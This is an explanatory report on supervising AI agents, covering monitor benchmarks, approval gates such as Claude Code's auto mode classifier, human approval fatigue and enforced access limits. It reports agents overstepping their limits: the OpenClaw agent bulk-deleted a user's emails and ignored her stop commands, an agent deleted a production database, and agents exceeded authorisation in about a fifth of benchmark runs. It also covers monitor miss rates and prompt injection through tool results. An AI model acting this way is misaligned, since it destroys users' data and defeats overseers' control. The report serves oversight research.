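The after-the-fact track tested how well 13 models could diagnose 62 failures that the agents repeated reliably. Grok 4.7 scored highest, with 51.3 points, and Claude Haiku 5.5 scored lowest, with 32.3. None of the 78 differences between pairs of models was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Claude Haiku 5.5 rose to 47.4 when it was allowed to reason for longer. There were five failures that no model could repair.

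In the live track, five models supervised 87 recorded runs, the same 62 failures plus 25 successes. They followed each run step by step without knowing how it ended. Before every refund, cancellation, email, stock adjustment or declaration that the task was finished, the supervisor could let the agent proceed or substitute another action. It could intervene only once per run.

| Model | Diagnosis after the failure | Live supervision of the same 62 runs | Interventions in the 25 successful runs |
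|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 47.1 | 45.5 | 2 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | not tested | 43.5 | 3 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 32.3 | 35.5 | 1 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 37.1 | 32.9 | 8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 45.2 | 30.6 | 3 |

GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best models at diagnosis but the weakest live supervisor. The gap between its performance on the two tasks was 14.5 points before rounding, with a 95 per cent interval from 5 to 23. If the model were equally good at both, a gap at least this large would occur in about two of every thousand such experiments (p = 0.002). For the other three models that did both tasks, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

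GPT-6.1 Sol intervened in all 62 failing runs and in only three of the 25 successful ones, but it seems to have used its one intervention per run badly. In 81 per cent of its interventions in failing runs, it made the agent read something, such as a policy or an order, compared with 41 to 48 per cent for the other supervisors. It also tended to intervene earlier than they did, and in 40 per cent of the runs it intervened before the step it named in its own diagnosis. This may have been too early to help, because an agent that reads the right policy at step 10 can still apply it wrongly at step 40.

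Too little reasoning may explain the gap. GPT-6.1 Sol produced about 1,000 tokens (pieces of text) per decision, while the two best supervisors produced about 6,000 and 9,000. The restriction to certain actions does not explain the gap, because in 90 per cent of its diagnoses GPT-6.1 Sol had already named a step where a live supervisor could have acted. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, one of the two best supervisors, is a small model that anyone can download. It had also produced 41 of the 62 failures when run without extended reasoning, so extended reasoning can let a model catch many mistakes that it makes without it.

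A company that chose its live monitor by the quality of its incident reports could therefore choose badly. But the evidence comes from one model in one simulated office, and three of the four comparisons showed no clear gap. The agents also made honest mistakes and hid nothing from the supervisor, whereas an agent with harmful aims might hide what it was doing. A real monitor could intervene more than once, which would make an early request to read the policy less wasteful. The score also counts completed tasks, so a supervisor that blocked a wrong refund but left the task unfinished would get no credit, despite preventing the loss.

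### Stopping an agent halfway

In one failed run, an agent issued refunds for several late orders, sent the customer a wrong or incomplete email, and declared the task finished. Seven of the 13 models replaced the email with one that led to success in all five continuations, compared with one in five for the placebo.

If a monitor had instead stopped the agent just before the email, the customer would have received money without an explanation, and the case would have stayed open. If it had stopped the agent two refunds earlier, the customer would also have received too little. Stopping the agent would have prevented the mistake, but someone would have had to find out which refunds had gone through and issue the rest. An agent that started again might pay some of them twice. Sah and colleagues' tests with lost confirmations showed that this danger is real.

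A bad correction can be worse than none. In the same run, Gemini 3.8 Flash changed the amount of the last refund, and the agent then failed in all five continuations, although it succeeded in three of five when it repeated its own refund.

A monitor therefore needs to know where it can safely stop the agent. It might let the agent finish a group of refunds that belong together and hold the next group, or stop at once and run compensating actions for the completed steps. Neither option works if the next step in the group is the dangerous one. In that case, leaving the task unfinished usually does less harm, though stopping halfway can also be dangerous, for example when an agent has shut down one server and not yet started its replacement. OpenClaw's *v2026.9.2* (2026), a release of an open-source agent program, lets eligible interrupted tasks resume after a restart. This is safe only if the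 program has an accurate record of what the agent had already done.

### From approving actions to interrupting them

People who use agents a lot tend to stop approving each action and instead step in when they see a reason to. Anthropic's February 2026 study followed this change in Claude Code, its coding agent. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can switch to automatic approval.

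| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | about 20% | over 40% |
| Turns in which the user interrupts | 5% | about 9% |

A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it stops. For newer users, the approval figures come from people with fewer than 50 sessions, and the interruption figures come from people with around ten. Automatic approval passed 40 per cent at about 750 sessions.

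Anthropic interprets the two trends as a change of strategy. New users who approve every step have little need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and watch for trouble. The Decoder, a news site, emphasized instead that experienced users grant more freedom but don't intervene much more often. The data fit both interpretations. Interruptions nearly double with experience, but about 91 per cent of experienced users' turns still run without one, and nobody knows how often the user was watching during those turns.

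Users most often interrupted Claude to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 per cent), or because it was slow, stuck or excessive (17 per cent). Others already had enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves. Most interruptions had little to do with preventing harm. Some of the corrections may have averted damage, but the interruption rate does not measure how often users stop a dangerous act in time.

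The study covers one product, which people use overwhelmingly for software, where they can test the result before releasing it. Part of the rise in automatic approval may come from users changing a default setting they never liked. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

### The OpenClaw inbox

In the same month, an experienced user tried and failed to interrupt an agent. Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, was using OpenClaw to sort her email. According to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, this had worked for weeks on a test inbox. She then gave the agent her real inbox and told it to suggest what to archive or delete, but not to act until she said so.

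The real inbox was so large that it triggered *compaction*, in which the software summarises older parts of a conversation that has grown too long for the model. Yue explained afterwards that the agent lost her instruction during compaction. The agent began deleting emails in bulk.

Willison (2026), a software developer, republished Yue's account and a screenshot of the conversation. At 6:00 pm she asked the agent what it was doing. At 6:01 she wrote "Do not do that", at 6:02 "Stop don't do anything" and at 6:03 "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept issuing commands. Yue could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was working on, "like I was defusing a bomb".

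TechBriefly (2026) reported that the agent had deleted more than 200 emails by the time it stopped. It then acknowledged that it had violated her instructions and saved a rule against bulk changes to email without her explicit approval. The rule is a correction only in a narrow sense, because it did not restore the deleted emails and, like the instruction the agent had lost, it works only if the agent follows it.

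Yue noticed the problem while it was happening and knew what she wanted to do, but her stop command did not work. Slow detection and inattention therefore did not cause most of the delay. About a day after her post, OpenClaw (2026) released a test version that treated "stop openclaw" and the exact message "do not do that" as commands to abort. The release notes do not mention her case, but they suggest that her messages had reached the agent as ordinary text, which the model could obey or ignore. OpenClaw's help page now also lists "stop don't do anything". The phrase has to be the entire message, so "stop deleting my emails" would apparently not count.

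Other messages still don't necessarily stop the agent. In OpenClaw's default mode, a new message steers a running agent without aborting a tool that is already running, and users must choose a separate mode for their latest message to abort the run. Even a working stop command has limits. GoClaw's *Panic Stop*, the manual for a similar feature in another agent program, lists network requests already sent among the things the feature cannot help with.

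A dependable stop command has to bypass the model. The surrounding software can end the agent's process or withdraw its access to the email account, regardless of what is in the model's context. Yue eventually stopped the agent by running to her computer, but a switch on her phone that cut off its access would have stopped it sooner.

### When intervening on demand is enough

Anthropic argues that people can oversee agents effectively without approving every action, so long as they can intervene when it matters. It warns regulators that requiring approval for each action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Approval also becomes less practical as tasks grow. In Anthropic's sample of customers' agents, 87 per cent of tool calls on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67 per cent on complex ones. Someone who follows the work as a whole may also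 notice that it is heading the wrong way, which is hard to see when reviewing one file edit at a time.

The agent can help decide when to stop. Claude Code paused to ask questions more often than users interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic cautions that Claude Code may not be pausing at the right moments. Yue's agent failed to wait despite explicit orders to do so.

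The argument for intervening on demand is strongest when harm builds up slowly or people can reverse it. A developer who notices after ten minutes that an agent is rewriting the wrong files can stop it and restore them. Yue's emails may have been recoverable too, since one of the agent's commands referred to moving messages to the trash. If the agent had been sending emails instead, each minute that commands to stop it failed would have led to more disclosures that couldn't be undone.

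Speed is the main argument against relying on users to watch an agent and interrupt it. The median turn in Claude Code lasts about 45 seconds, so a user who looks at the screen once a minute will find many turns already over. By January 2026, the longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than 45 minutes, which is longer than most people can watch closely. In a turn of any length, the dangerous part may be a single call that takes less than a second. The agent at PocketOS deleted the production database with one request, which even a developer watching the screen could hardly have read in time.

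An operator can let people intervene as needed in most of the work and hold only irreversible calls for review. Such calls were rare in Anthropic's sample, so the agent would seldom have to wait for a decision, provided the operator can identify them.

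## Approval before each action by people and by classifiers

An approval gate makes an agent wait for a decision before it acts, so the protection is only as good as that decision. In coding agents, users used to make these decisions by answering one prompt after another. Anthropic has since made *auto mode*, in which a classifier decides, the default in Claude Code. New terminal sessions now start in this mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

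### How a person approves an action

A typical gate in a coding agent works like this:

1. The agent requests a tool call, and the software that runs the agent holds it.
2. The software compares the call with its permission rules. Some calls, such as reading a file, go ahead without a question.
3. For other calls, a prompt shows the user the proposed command.
4. She allows it, refuses it, or chooses "don't ask again" for commands of that type.
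5. If she allows it, the software runs the call. If she refuses, the agent has to try something else or stop.

At step 4 she has to work out what the command will do, and the prompt often doesn't help. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt to run a file called setup.py. The prompt looks routine, but her approval covers whatever code the file contains. User review was part of the problem in 105 of the 290 incident reports in the study. In 80 of those 105, the users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt gave them too little information (a few reports involved both).

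People also get used to prompts. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cites research on browser warnings, which found that repeated exposure can reduce attention. Developers report similar habits with agents. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents about seven types of action, including destructive commands and reading files that contain secrets. Sixty-four per cent said they often approved at least one type without close review.

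Among developers who closely checked most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61 per cent often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67 per cent of other developers, a gap that chance could easily explain. Reading the code afterwards does not make up for skipping that review, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the code.

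Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful either. Those who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to approve without close review (70 per cent) than those who had not (43 per cent). The gap remained after adjustment for how often and how long people had used agents, which might otherwise have explained it. Developers who inspected *diffs*, which show exactly what changed in a file, were less likely to approve destructive commands. The survey relied on self-reports, and its sample does not represent developers in general.

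### How auto mode decides

In March 2026 Anthropic described the design in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The software sorts each tool call by how much harm it could do.

| Type of call | What happens | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reading and searching files, and calls that match a user's own narrow rules | Goes ahead | Reading changes nothing, and the user has already approved the rest |
| Writing or editing files inside the project | Goes ahead | People can review the edits through version control |
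| Everything else, including shell commands, web requests, outside tools and files elsewhere | Goes to the classifier | The harm may be hard to undo |

The gate therefore relies on a corrective method for edits inside the project. This works if somebody reviews them before anyone depends on them.

The classifier is a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the March version. It first acts as a fast filter, deciding only whether to block the call, with instructions to block if in doubt. If the filter flags the call, the model reviews the same material again, reasoning step by step before it decides. Most calls pass the filter, so few need the slower check.

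The classifier has more than twenty default rules for what to block, covering destroying or leaking data, weakening security, running untrusted code and interfering with other people's work. It must also judge whether the user authorised the action. Anything the agent chose on its own counts as unauthorised until the user approves it.

In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of the code). The agent found branches on the shared server that matched a pattern and tried to delete them. Auto mode would block this, because the user may have meant only the branches on her own machine.

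### Why the classifier does not read the agent's arguments

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own comments because they could mislead the classifier, which is a language model, into approving an action it should block. For example, the agent might write that the user had "implicitly approved" a deletion, or that the files were certainly its own.

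Anthropic also removes tool results from the classifier's input. Tool results are the usual route for *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads. If a page tells the agent to send the company's passwords to an outside address, the classifier never receives that text. It does receive the agent's attempt to send the passwords, which nothing in the user's messages permits. A separate program scans tool results and warns the agent about suspicious ones.

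Anthropic chose this design partly on the basis of experiments. The classifier did worse on a set of overreaching actions when it received the agent's comments and the tool results. When it received only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but also blocked things that users had plainly asked for. However, under the chosen design, if an agent cancels job "abc123" and the user never mentioned that ID, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked it up or made it up.

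OpenAI made a different choice for Auto-review, the equivalent gate in its coding agent Codex. According to OpenAI's documentation, the reviewing model receives the agent's visible updates and tool outputs, but not its hidden reasoning. It can also look up missing facts, so it could check who owns a job. This also means it reads more text that an agent or attacker could use to mislead it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that testers found ways to mislead it into approving commands, but does not say that the extra text was the cause.

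In an outside test of prompt injection commissioned by Anthropic, no attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 19 per cent succeeded without Auto-review and 5.83 per cent with it. Most of the difference between the two systems probably comes from the agents, because only 0.09 per cent of attacks succeeded against the Claude models even without a gate, so the test doesn't show which design is better.

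### What happens after a refusal

When auto mode blocks a call, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way without working around the block. After three blocked calls in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. If no user is present, it ends the process.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes some actions that auto mode blocked inside the company. After an upload to an internal drive failed, an agent tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked this and prompted the user to decide what to do. It also blocked an agent that tried to stop processes across about 2,000 groups of running programs and had queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of processors.

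Automated review can reduce how often people have to approve an agent's actions. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions by Codex inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within a *sandbox*, an isolated area with limited access, and needed no approval. Under manual approval, the user would have had to answer requests for the other 720. Auto-review checked them instead and refused seven. The agent then found a safer way to continue in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three.

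The limit on refusals matters because each new attempt gives the classifier another chance to make a mistake. Suppose an agent tries three ways to reach the same harmful result, and the classifier has a 17 per cent chance of missing each one independently, the miss rate Anthropic measured in March. At least one attempt would get through 43 per cent of the time.

### Ten dangerous actions in ten thousand

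The *miss rate* is the share of dangerous actions that a check lets through, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of harmless actions that it blocks. Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, and misses on 52 real actions in which Claude went beyond what the user had authorised. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, ten of which are dangerous.

| | Fast filter alone | Filter and slower check |
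|---|---|---|
| Measured false-alarm rate | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Measured miss rate | 6.6% | 17% |
| Expected false alarms among 9,990 harmless actions | about 849 | about 40 |
| Expected misses among ten dangerous actions | 0.7 | 1.7 |
| Chance of at least one miss, if misses are independent | 49% | 84% |

The last figure for the full system is 1 − 0.83<sup>10</sup>. Auto mode would stop most of the dangerous actions and hardly disturb the work, but one or two dangerous actions would probably get through. That would be an excellent result if each could do only a little damage, but the company should not rely on auto mode alone if any of them could wipe the only copy of a database.

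The slower check prevents about 810 false alarms but lets through about one more dangerous action. If each false alarm wastes a minute, the slower check is worthwhile as long as the damage from an extra miss takes less than about 13 hours to repair. Rebuilding a test server might take less time than that, but no amount of work can make a customer's leaked records private again. An operator could therefore let the fast filter's refusals stand for irreversible actions, or send them to a person.

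The 17 per cent figure is uncertain because it rests on only 52 actions. Its 95 per cent interval runs from about 9 to 30 per cent, so the chance of missing at least one action in ten could be from about 60 to 97 per cent. The sample also includes only actions that an employee refused or that someone flagged later. It therefore omits dangerous actions that nobody noticed, which may also be harder for the classifier to detect.

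In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who tells an agent to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history. These misses probably cluster around vague instructions, so they are unlikely to be independent. A company may see several in a day if its staff write vague instructions, but few if they write precise ones. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a miss rate of 81 per cent in a stress test of 128 deliberately ambiguous requests, a very different workload from ordinary use.

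### People against the classifier

Anthropic wrote in March that auto mode was a substantial improvement for users who had turned off all approval prompts, but "arguably a regression" for those who carefully approved every action by hand. By August, it had evidence about how carefully people review actions before approving them.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it in 13.6 per cent of cases, while auto mode blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

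| | Auto mode blocked the command | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode allowed, the testers refused only six, or about 5 per cent. Requiring approval from both auto mode and a person would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent, but every action would have needed a prompt.

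The testers also refused fewer of the dangerous commands as prompts accumulated, from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate stayed the same.

However, the testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose. An engineer may check more carefully when a command would delete her own company's database. The commands were also clearly dangerous, so we can infer little about ambiguous cases from the 89 per cent figure.

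Anthropic also has some evidence from real work. It had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3 per cent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. Users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, such as in how risky their tasks were. Still, the difference was in the same direction as in the experiment.

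People did much better in an experiment with a different kind of prompt. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people without a software background to supervise a simulated assistant for a day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6 per cent of those seven actions.

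Several things may explain the gap between 13.6 and 59.6 per cent. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, there were only 18 of them, and more than a third should have been refused. Having just refused one request gives a person a reason to read the next. The overreaching actions were also mild, and some people may have wanted the lounge pass. The two rates therefore do not measure the same skill, but they suggest that people's poor performance with shell commands is partly due to the prompts.

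### Running the command before judging it

The effects of a command are often hard to predict from its text, even for an attentive reader. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a standard command that removes old build files and then rebuilds a program. What it deletes depends on instructions in another file, so the same command can remove only the build files in one project and also remove the source code and its history in another.

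Their program, Caper, tries each command out first:

1. It saves a snapshot of the agent's isolated workspace, which has no network connection.
2. It runs the command there and records which files changed, which secrets the command read and what it tried to send.
3. A language model compares a short report of these effects with the user's request.
4. If the model approves, the changes stay and the agent receives the output. If not, Caper restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason.

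Caper is a blocking method even though the command runs before the verdict, because no change becomes final and no data leaves the workspace until then. Wu, Chen and colleagues compared it with other systems on two benchmarks. SABER has 682 tasks in which an agent can easily do harm while carrying out a legitimate request. The other, YoloFS-Ext, has 102 tasks in which the harm is hidden inside a tool the user asks the agent to run. Each of these tasks is paired with a harmless version that has the same request and command.

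| | Harm on SABER | Harm with hidden tools | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | 19.7% | 71.6% | – |
| YoloFS: the agent reviews its changes afterwards | 21.2% | 35.3% | – |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 6.9% | 2.0% |
| Caper | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

YoloFS shows the agent what each command changed and lets it undo the damage. This halved the harm from hidden tools, which deleted or overwrote files, because the agent could often restore the files. It did not help on SABER. Some of the harm there came from sending passwords or keys elsewhere, which the agent couldn't undo.

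Observing the effects also made the gate more precise. The same approving model blocked 62 per cent of the harmless twins without the report of effects and 1 per cent with it. Another version, which had to predict the effects from the files, prevented even more harm than Caper but also blocked 62 per cent of the twins. Observing the effects adds only about half a second to each command the gate allows.

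Wu, Chen and colleagues designed the hidden-tool benchmark themselves around the problem Caper solves, so it probably overstates how well Caper works. Neither benchmark includes an attacker who knows about Caper and writes a tool that behaves well in the sandbox. Caper also can't rehearse actions that take effect outside the workspace. It could show that a script would try to send a customer an email, but someone would still have to decide whether the customer should receive that message.

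### Where to put the question

Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts but reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents. Most commands are harmless, so even a careful person would approve nearly all of them, and people may reject a plan because they prefer another solution, not because it is dangerous. The difference in rates therefore doesn't prove that people read plans and ignore prompts.

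Even so, it makes sense to ask the user about a plan. The plan describes the work in terms she knows, and she is the best judge of what she wants. She answers once instead of before each action, and she can change the plan before the agent has done anything. In the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 57 per cent of developers wanted agents to stop and ask when instructions were ambiguous. Asking at the planning stage could also prevent some of auto mode's misses, which often come from a wrong guess about what the user agreed to.

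Approving a plan can't replace a gate on actions, though, because the agent may later do something that the plan did not mention. A plan for the PocketOS agent's task would probably not have listed deleting the production database. In the same survey, 65 per cent of developers wanted a check-in before changes to critical, production or security-sensitive code. They would then be asked for approval a second time, closer to the point where the agent could do harm.

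Letting users decide in advance which actions they want to be asked about may not work well. In Yan's experiment, one group set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions later. This group saw 10.9 prompts on average instead of 18, but it blocked only about 40 per cent of the overreaching actions. It approved two thirds of the overreaching actions it was asked about, compared with 40 per cent in the group that reviewed every action by hand.

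Perhaps people felt that they had already dealt with the risk by setting the rules, though Yan did not test this. The comparison is also imperfect, because the first group saw prompts only for the kinds of action they had marked "ask", and Yan added some participants to that group after random assignment had ended. The result was similar without those participants. The "ask" setting, a middle option between "allow" and "never", protects users only if they reject the actions that should be blocked.

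### Whether agents push people out of the loop

Answering approval prompts may also do lasting damage to people's ability to oversee agents. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that "oversight degrades the overseer". It builds on the "irony of automation", which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared she is when she has to take over.

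With agents, they argue, the decline happens in stages. The user has to do her own job while supervising an agent that produces more material than she can follow, so she starts to rely on quick impressions, such as whether an explanation sounds fluent. As she does less of the work herself, she loses the skill she would need to spot a serious mistake. Finally, if developers train the agent to treat her approvals as success, it may learn to write confident summaries that are easy to approve, and its next proposals would get even less scrutiny.

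The evidence is uneven across these stages. The 1,053 testers became less careful within a single session, which fits the claim about fatigue but doesn't show that people lose skill over months. Evidence of lasting decline comes mostly from other uses of automation and AI. Mitchell and colleagues describe the training loop as a potential one. They also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent acts and requires the user to authorise each step in time.

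The counterargument is that people can supervise agents well if they are asked for approval less often and at better moments. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) treats a reviewer's attention as a limited supply that each question reduces. In its simulation, a reviewer catches every dangerous action for the first *C* reviews. Her reliability then falls by two percentage points with each further review until it reaches 20 per cent. If *C* is 25, she catches 60 per cent of dangerous actions at her 45th review and 20 per cent from her 65th onward.

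Turan applied this model to 125 deliberately difficult actions. With *C* at 25, a gate that required approval for every action let through 57 per cent of the dangerous ones, because the reviewer was soon exhausted. The best gate required approval for 64 per cent of the actions and let through 42 per cent of the dangerous ones. An attacker could exploit a gate that requires too many approvals. When Turan hid one malicious action behind 50 harmless ones, it got through 40 per cent of the time if the gate required approval for most routine actions, but never if the gate required approval for about a quarter of them.

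Turan acknowledges that these results follow from the assumption that the reviewer tires in this way, and he did not test any people. The drop from 17 to 5 per cent among Anthropic's testers supports the assumption that detection falls as prompts accumulate. But those testers missed most dangerous commands even at the start, so fatigue can explain only part of the problem. Yan's group with standing rules saw fewer prompts and did worse. Asking less often may preserve whatever attention people have, but they also need prompts they can understand and a reason to expect that some requests are bad.

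Mitchell and colleagues would probably accept much of this, since they also treat expert attention as scarce. They suggest specifying in advance what an agent may do without approval, and grouping related changes so a person can judge them together. For consequential actions, they would have the reviewer check specific facts before the agent proceeds, or record her own view before she sees the agent's. They also propose measures that don't depend on her being alert at the time, such as compulsory breaks, rotating people between tasks, and separating the reviewer from anyone who benefits if the action goes ahead. These measures take time, and there is some evidence that users dislike systems that make them think harder.

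Auto mode removes most of the prompts that wear people out, but it also gives users fewer occasions to look at what the agent is doing. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. Although people caught very little in the experiment, an engineer who gets one question a week about a database she runs is in a very different position from a tester who gets a fifty-first prompt about someone else's code. Her company can test her reviewing by occasionally planting a dangerous-looking request that cannot run, as Mitchell and colleagues propose. If she approves three out of ten of these requests, the company needs another safeguard for actions that nobody can undo.

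## Limits fixed before the agent starts work

A fixed limit removes some actions in advance, whereas an approval gate leaves every action possible until a person or system refuses it. An agent whose only access to a database is a read-only account cannot delete a table, even if its instructions or a malicious web page contain a command to do so, and nobody has to notice the attempt for it to fail.

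A sandbox limits what an agent can reach. Understanding AI's *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard* describes a version of Claude Code that could use only the files in its working directory. OpenAI's Codex and Google's Jules went further and ran each copy of the agent in its own virtual machine, a simulated computer separate from the user's. The user could let such an agent work without approving each step. If she disliked the result, she could delete that copy and start another.

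Security engineers use the term *principle of least privilege* for giving each person or program only the access its task requires. Understanding AI points out that this is easier with agents than with employees. An employee does many different things in a week, and her manager can't predict every file she will need, but a company can create a new copy of an agent for each task and give it only the access that task requires. *ActGov* (2026) describes software that allows an agent the minimum set of tools for its task, then checks each call to those tools against further rules.

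A spending cap limits the total loss only if it covers all of an agent's purchases and all copies of the agent. Suppose a company gives an agent a payment card with a limit of £50 per purchase. The agent can still make 400 purchases and spend £20,000. A limit of £200 on the card's total spending holds the loss to £200, however many mistakes the agent makes. But if the company runs 100 copies of the agent, each with its own card, together they can still spend £20,000.

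An absolute prohibition rules out one kind of action in all circumstances. For example, the company might bar its agent from ever deleting a backup. Staff then have to delete old backups themselves when storage runs out, even though the agent could usually have done it safely. The benefit is that neither the agent nor an attacker can argue for an exception.

### Instructions and enforced limits

An instruction is text that the model may misread, lose or act against, whereas other software enforces a limit whatever the model does. When Summer Yue told her agent not to delete any email until she said so, she gave it an instruction. Read-only access to her inbox would have been a limit. *Agentao* (2026), a design for software that runs agents, does not treat natural-language instructions as a reliable security boundary and leaves enforcement to the program around the model.

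In October 2026 researchers at Northeastern University, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of North Carolina measured how often agents exceed their authority when no such software stops them. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, built their test in five steps:

1. They collected 44 documented cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user asked for.
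2. For each case they wrote down the user's request, what would count as completing it, and which actions would exceed it.
3. They turned the cases into simulated tasks, then varied the setting, the stakes and the pressure on the agent. This gave 286 tasks in ten fields, including travel, finance and healthcare.
4. They ran every task once with four models, each at two levels of reasoning effort and in three software frameworks, which made 6,864 runs.
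5. Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, read the full record of each run and judged whether the agent had completed the task and whether it had taken any of the listed actions. A person who judged 100 of the runs independently agreed with 97 of its verdicts on authority.

In one task, the user asked the agent to diagnose a programming error and consult an online forum. The agent found the right fix, but it also posted sensitive code to the forum from the user's account. The simulation deliberately did not block such actions. A simulated user was available throughout but replied only if the agent asked something.

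Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2 per cent of runs. The rate ranged from 10.5 per cent for one configuration of GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6 per cent for one of GLM 5.3. More reasoning made almost no difference overall (19.3 per cent at low effort and 19.1 per cent at high effort). In matched pairs of tasks, agents exceeded their authority in 17.9 per cent of runs when doing so would cause direct harm and in 20.8 per cent when it would not, a difference that chance could explain.

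Agents overstepped in 23.5 per cent of runs under ordinary pressures, such as a vague request or a permitted route that took extra steps, compared with 17.6 per cent when someone had planted malicious instructions. Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0 per cent of runs, and the others in 21.6 per cent. This doesn't prove that asking caused the lower rate, and real users may be slower to answer than the simulated one, or less clear about what they want.

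The tasks reproduce situations that had already encouraged agents to overstep, so the 19.2 per cent figure does not estimate how often they do so in everyday use. The figure may also miss some violations, because the judge looked only for the listed actions. Zhang, Li and colleagues checked that the task materials did not reveal the boundary, so the test mostly measured how agents interpret the scope of a request. Agents might break an explicit ban less often.

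Enforced limits would have easily prevented some of these violations. An account that could read the forum but not post to it would have kept the code private. Other violations require only the access that the task itself requires. In one task, the user wanted the AI agent to send a list of performance dates to a booking agent, but it was forbidden to send the full export of her records, which included ticket barcodes and guest lists. An AI agent that can email the dates can also email the export. To enforce that boundary, someone would have to give it a file containing only the dates.

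Cleaning up files poses the same difficulty. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) describes an example from a study led by Yubin Qu of Griffith University, in which Claude Code removed every file it could see during a clean-up, including the only copy of a production system's credentials. A clean-up agent must be able to delete some files, so the limit has to specify which ones.

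### Which rules software can enforce

Even software that never fails can't enforce every rule. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Fred Schneider studied mechanisms that watch a program's steps and halt it when it is about to break a rule. He showed that they can enforce only *safety properties*, which are rules of the form "nothing bad happens". If a run breaks such a rule, it does so at a definite step, and nothing the program does later can undo the violation.

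One of his examples is a rule that a program may not send a message after it has read a file. To enforce this rule, the mechanism needs to record only whether the program has read a file.

| What has happened so far | The program tries to read a file | The program tries to send a message |
|---|---|---|
| It has not read a file | Allow, and remember that it has read one | Allow |
| It has read a file | Allow | Halt |

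The mechanism can enforce only safety properties because its only input is the steps taken so far in a single run. If a rule allowed later steps to make up for a bad start, the mechanism would have to halt the run or let it continue before it was clear whether the run would satisfy the rule.

Schneider contrasts this with a rule that a customer who pays must receive the service. The mechanism can prevent the seller from doing anything else after the payment, but it can't make the seller deliver. If it halts the seller's program, the customer has paid for nothing. Similarly, a monitor that halts an agent halfway through a series of refunds leaves some customers without their refunds.

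Halting a program early never breaks a safety property, so a mechanism that halts every agent at its first step enforces every such property. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), therefore require that everything a good mechanism lets through obey the rule, and that the mechanism preserve the effect of runs that already obeyed it. These requirements amount to a miss rate and a false-alarm rate of zero.

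They proved that a mechanism can enforce more rules if it can also suppress a program's actions and insert others. Such a mechanism can appear to accept an action but hold it back until the whole sequence is acceptable. In Schneider's shop, it could hold the customer's payment until the seller's program had also ordered the delivery, and only then release both. Database transactions use the same idea.

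The method fails when the program needs a real response from outside. Ligatti and colleagues give email as an example. A mechanism that only simulates sending a message won't get a reply, so it has to decide whether to allow the email before seeing what happens next.

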